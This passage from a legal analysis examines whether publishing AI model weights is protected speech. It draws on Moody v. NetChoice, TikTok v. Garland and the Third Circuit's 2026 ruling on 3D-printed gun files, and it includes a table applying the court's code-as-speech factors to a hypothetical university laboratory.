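Of the rulings, *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court decided on 1 July 2024, helps developers most. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts into a feed according to its own standards, and that a state may not interfere merely to achieve a better balance of views.

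This ruling strengthened the suggestion in CDT's comment that decisions about what a model may say are editorial. A clear precedent would now count against a law telling developers to make their models more neutral. The ruling is less useful to a developer that wants to publish weights, because Facebook applies its standards to its feed every day, while a developer that publishes weights gives up control over what the model says, and the next user can train the standards out.

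Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Kagan's opinion and wrote separately about automation. She thought an algorithm might simply carry out a human choice, such as a decision to remove posts supporting a particular cause. But she doubted whether the same is true when a platform uses an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a large language model determines what counts as hateful. Her example is close to how developers train chat models, since they set general aims and the model produces answers that nobody chose individually. She left the question open, and no other justice joined her opinion.

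*Moody* also makes it harder to get a restriction on weights struck down for everyone, because a challenger seeking that result has to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had considered only the laws' main applications, such as Facebook's feed, and not others, such as direct messages. A ban on releasing large models might cover chatbots, image generators and models of DNA, and even Paradis would not protect all of them equally. A developer would do better to challenge the ban's application to its own model.

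### National security after *TikTok*

*TikTok v. Garland* helps the government. Congress had barred app stores and hosting companies in the United States from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold the app's American business. Congress feared that China could collect data on 170 million American users and secretly manipulate what they saw. On 17 January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law as it applied to TikTok.

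The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law had to pass First Amendment scrutiny. It held that preventing data collection was a content-neutral purpose and applied intermediate scrutiny. It found that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone, so it did not have to decide whether fear of manipulation was an acceptable reason.

CDT had relied on the *Turner Broadcasting* requirement that the government prove the harms it fears. *TikTok* showed that this requirement may be easy to meet when national security is involved. The justices accepted a reasonable prediction based on substantial evidence, without proof that China had already used TikTok's data against Americans, and they gave Congress's prediction substantial deference. TikTok's proposals for less drastic measures did not help it under intermediate scrutiny.

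A government defending a limit on weights would cite all of this, but its position would differ from the TikTok case in two ways. Congress had acted on a public record after years of investigation and negotiation, whereas Commerce wrote to Anthropic in private. Also, a foreign adversary could control TikTok, but no one controls an American laboratory that posts its weights in the same sense. The Court stressed that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry.

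Chinese open models look more like TikTok. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban the import of AI technology developed in China, which could reach people who download DeepSeek's weights. The data-collection argument that won in *TikTok* works poorly here, because the app sent users' data to its owner, while a person who runs downloaded weights on her own computer sends nothing to the developer. The government would need another reason, such as hidden security flaws in the model, which would be content-neutral. A ban justified by Chinese propaganda in the model's answers would be content-based, and an American who wanted to read those answers could cite *Lamont v. Postmaster General*.

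### The gun files and the split over code

The ruling that most weakens the commenters' case came from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, including the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who was not a licensed or registered gun manufacturer. The company and a gun rights group sued, arguing that the files were speech.

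On 12 February 2026, three judges unanimously upheld the dismissal of *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Cheryl Krause accepted that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that courts cannot assume that it does, because code is "inherently functional". Anyone seeking protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Blackman and Flores (2026) reprint the opinion and ask the Supreme Court to overturn it.

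Krause expressly declined to follow *Junger*, in which Judge Martin had compared source code to a musical score. Krause replied that a score has no purely functional use, whereas some code does nothing except run a machine. She also borrowed Orin Kerr's bank robbery argument and compared code to aeronautical charts, which other courts have treated as tools. She read *Sorrell*, the case on pharmacy records, as leaving open whether those records were speech, which weakens any claim that weights are protected simply because they are data.

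CDT wrote in 2024 that the appeals courts had consistently found code expressive. That was an overstatement then, and it is now wrong about how courts decide whether code is speech. The Sixth Circuit considers what code does only after accepting that it is speech, while the Third Circuit considers it from the start. Blackman and Flores report that a federal trial judge in Florida adopted Krause's approach within two weeks.

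Her test favors developers more than Rozenshtein's weighing test does, because it excludes only purely functional code, meaning code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. She listed five factors for courts to consider, and the table applies them to a hypothetical university laboratory that posts weights alongside a paper.

| Krause's consideration | What the laboratory could claim | What the government could reply |
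|---|---|---|
| Technical nature of the code | Researchers can analyse the weights with software | Nobody can read them directly |
| How people use it | Other groups test the model for bias and memorised text | Most people who download it only run it |
| Who communicates with whom | Scientists share results with other scientists | The weights give instructions to a computer |
| Purpose | To let others check the paper's findings | To supply a working model |
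| What it communicates | Facts about what the model learned | Nothing that the paper does not explain better |

The laboratory would have a reasonable chance of passing this first stage. Hugging Face gave the NTIA a list of research that needs access to weights, and although it offered the list as a policy argument, this is the sort of evidence Krause wanted. A company that posts a chat model with only a licence and installation instructions would find it harder to fill in the middle column.

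Defense Distributed lost largely because it gave the court little evidence. It listed file types and asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, without explaining what the files communicated. It refused the trial judge's offer to let it add details. Krause therefore did not decide whether the gun files are speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that the ruling improves technology companies' chances of protection if judges find their code expressive enough.

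Like weights, the gun files need software before they mean anything to a person, and in that respect they are a closer comparison than Bernstein's program was. One common format stores an object as a long list of triangles. Hardly anyone could recognise a pistol from the coordinates, but software turns them into a picture that anyone can understand. Unlike weights, though, a gun file already holds the finished picture, just as Judge Patel's piano roll already holds the music.

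Blackman and Flores asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". They quoted Barrett's remark in *Moody* about algorithms that carry out human choices, but not her doubts about AI. New Jersey at first declined to respond. The case docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), shows that the Court then requested a response, which means at least one justice wanted to look more closely. The state filed its opposition on 25 November, and the petition was still pending at the start of December.

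The justices could take the case without ruling on code. The petition also asks whether the lawsuit belonged in Texas, and a ruling for the company on that point could vacate Krause's opinion without replacing it. A victory on the second question, which concerns code, would not settle the status of weights, because the company wants protection for code that communicates, and the disagreement since 2024 has been about whether weights communicate anything.

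Blackman and Flores cite no ruling on publishing model weights among their code cases, though one protecting weights would have helped them. A trial court may have addressed the question, but the appeals courts do not seem to have ruled on it.
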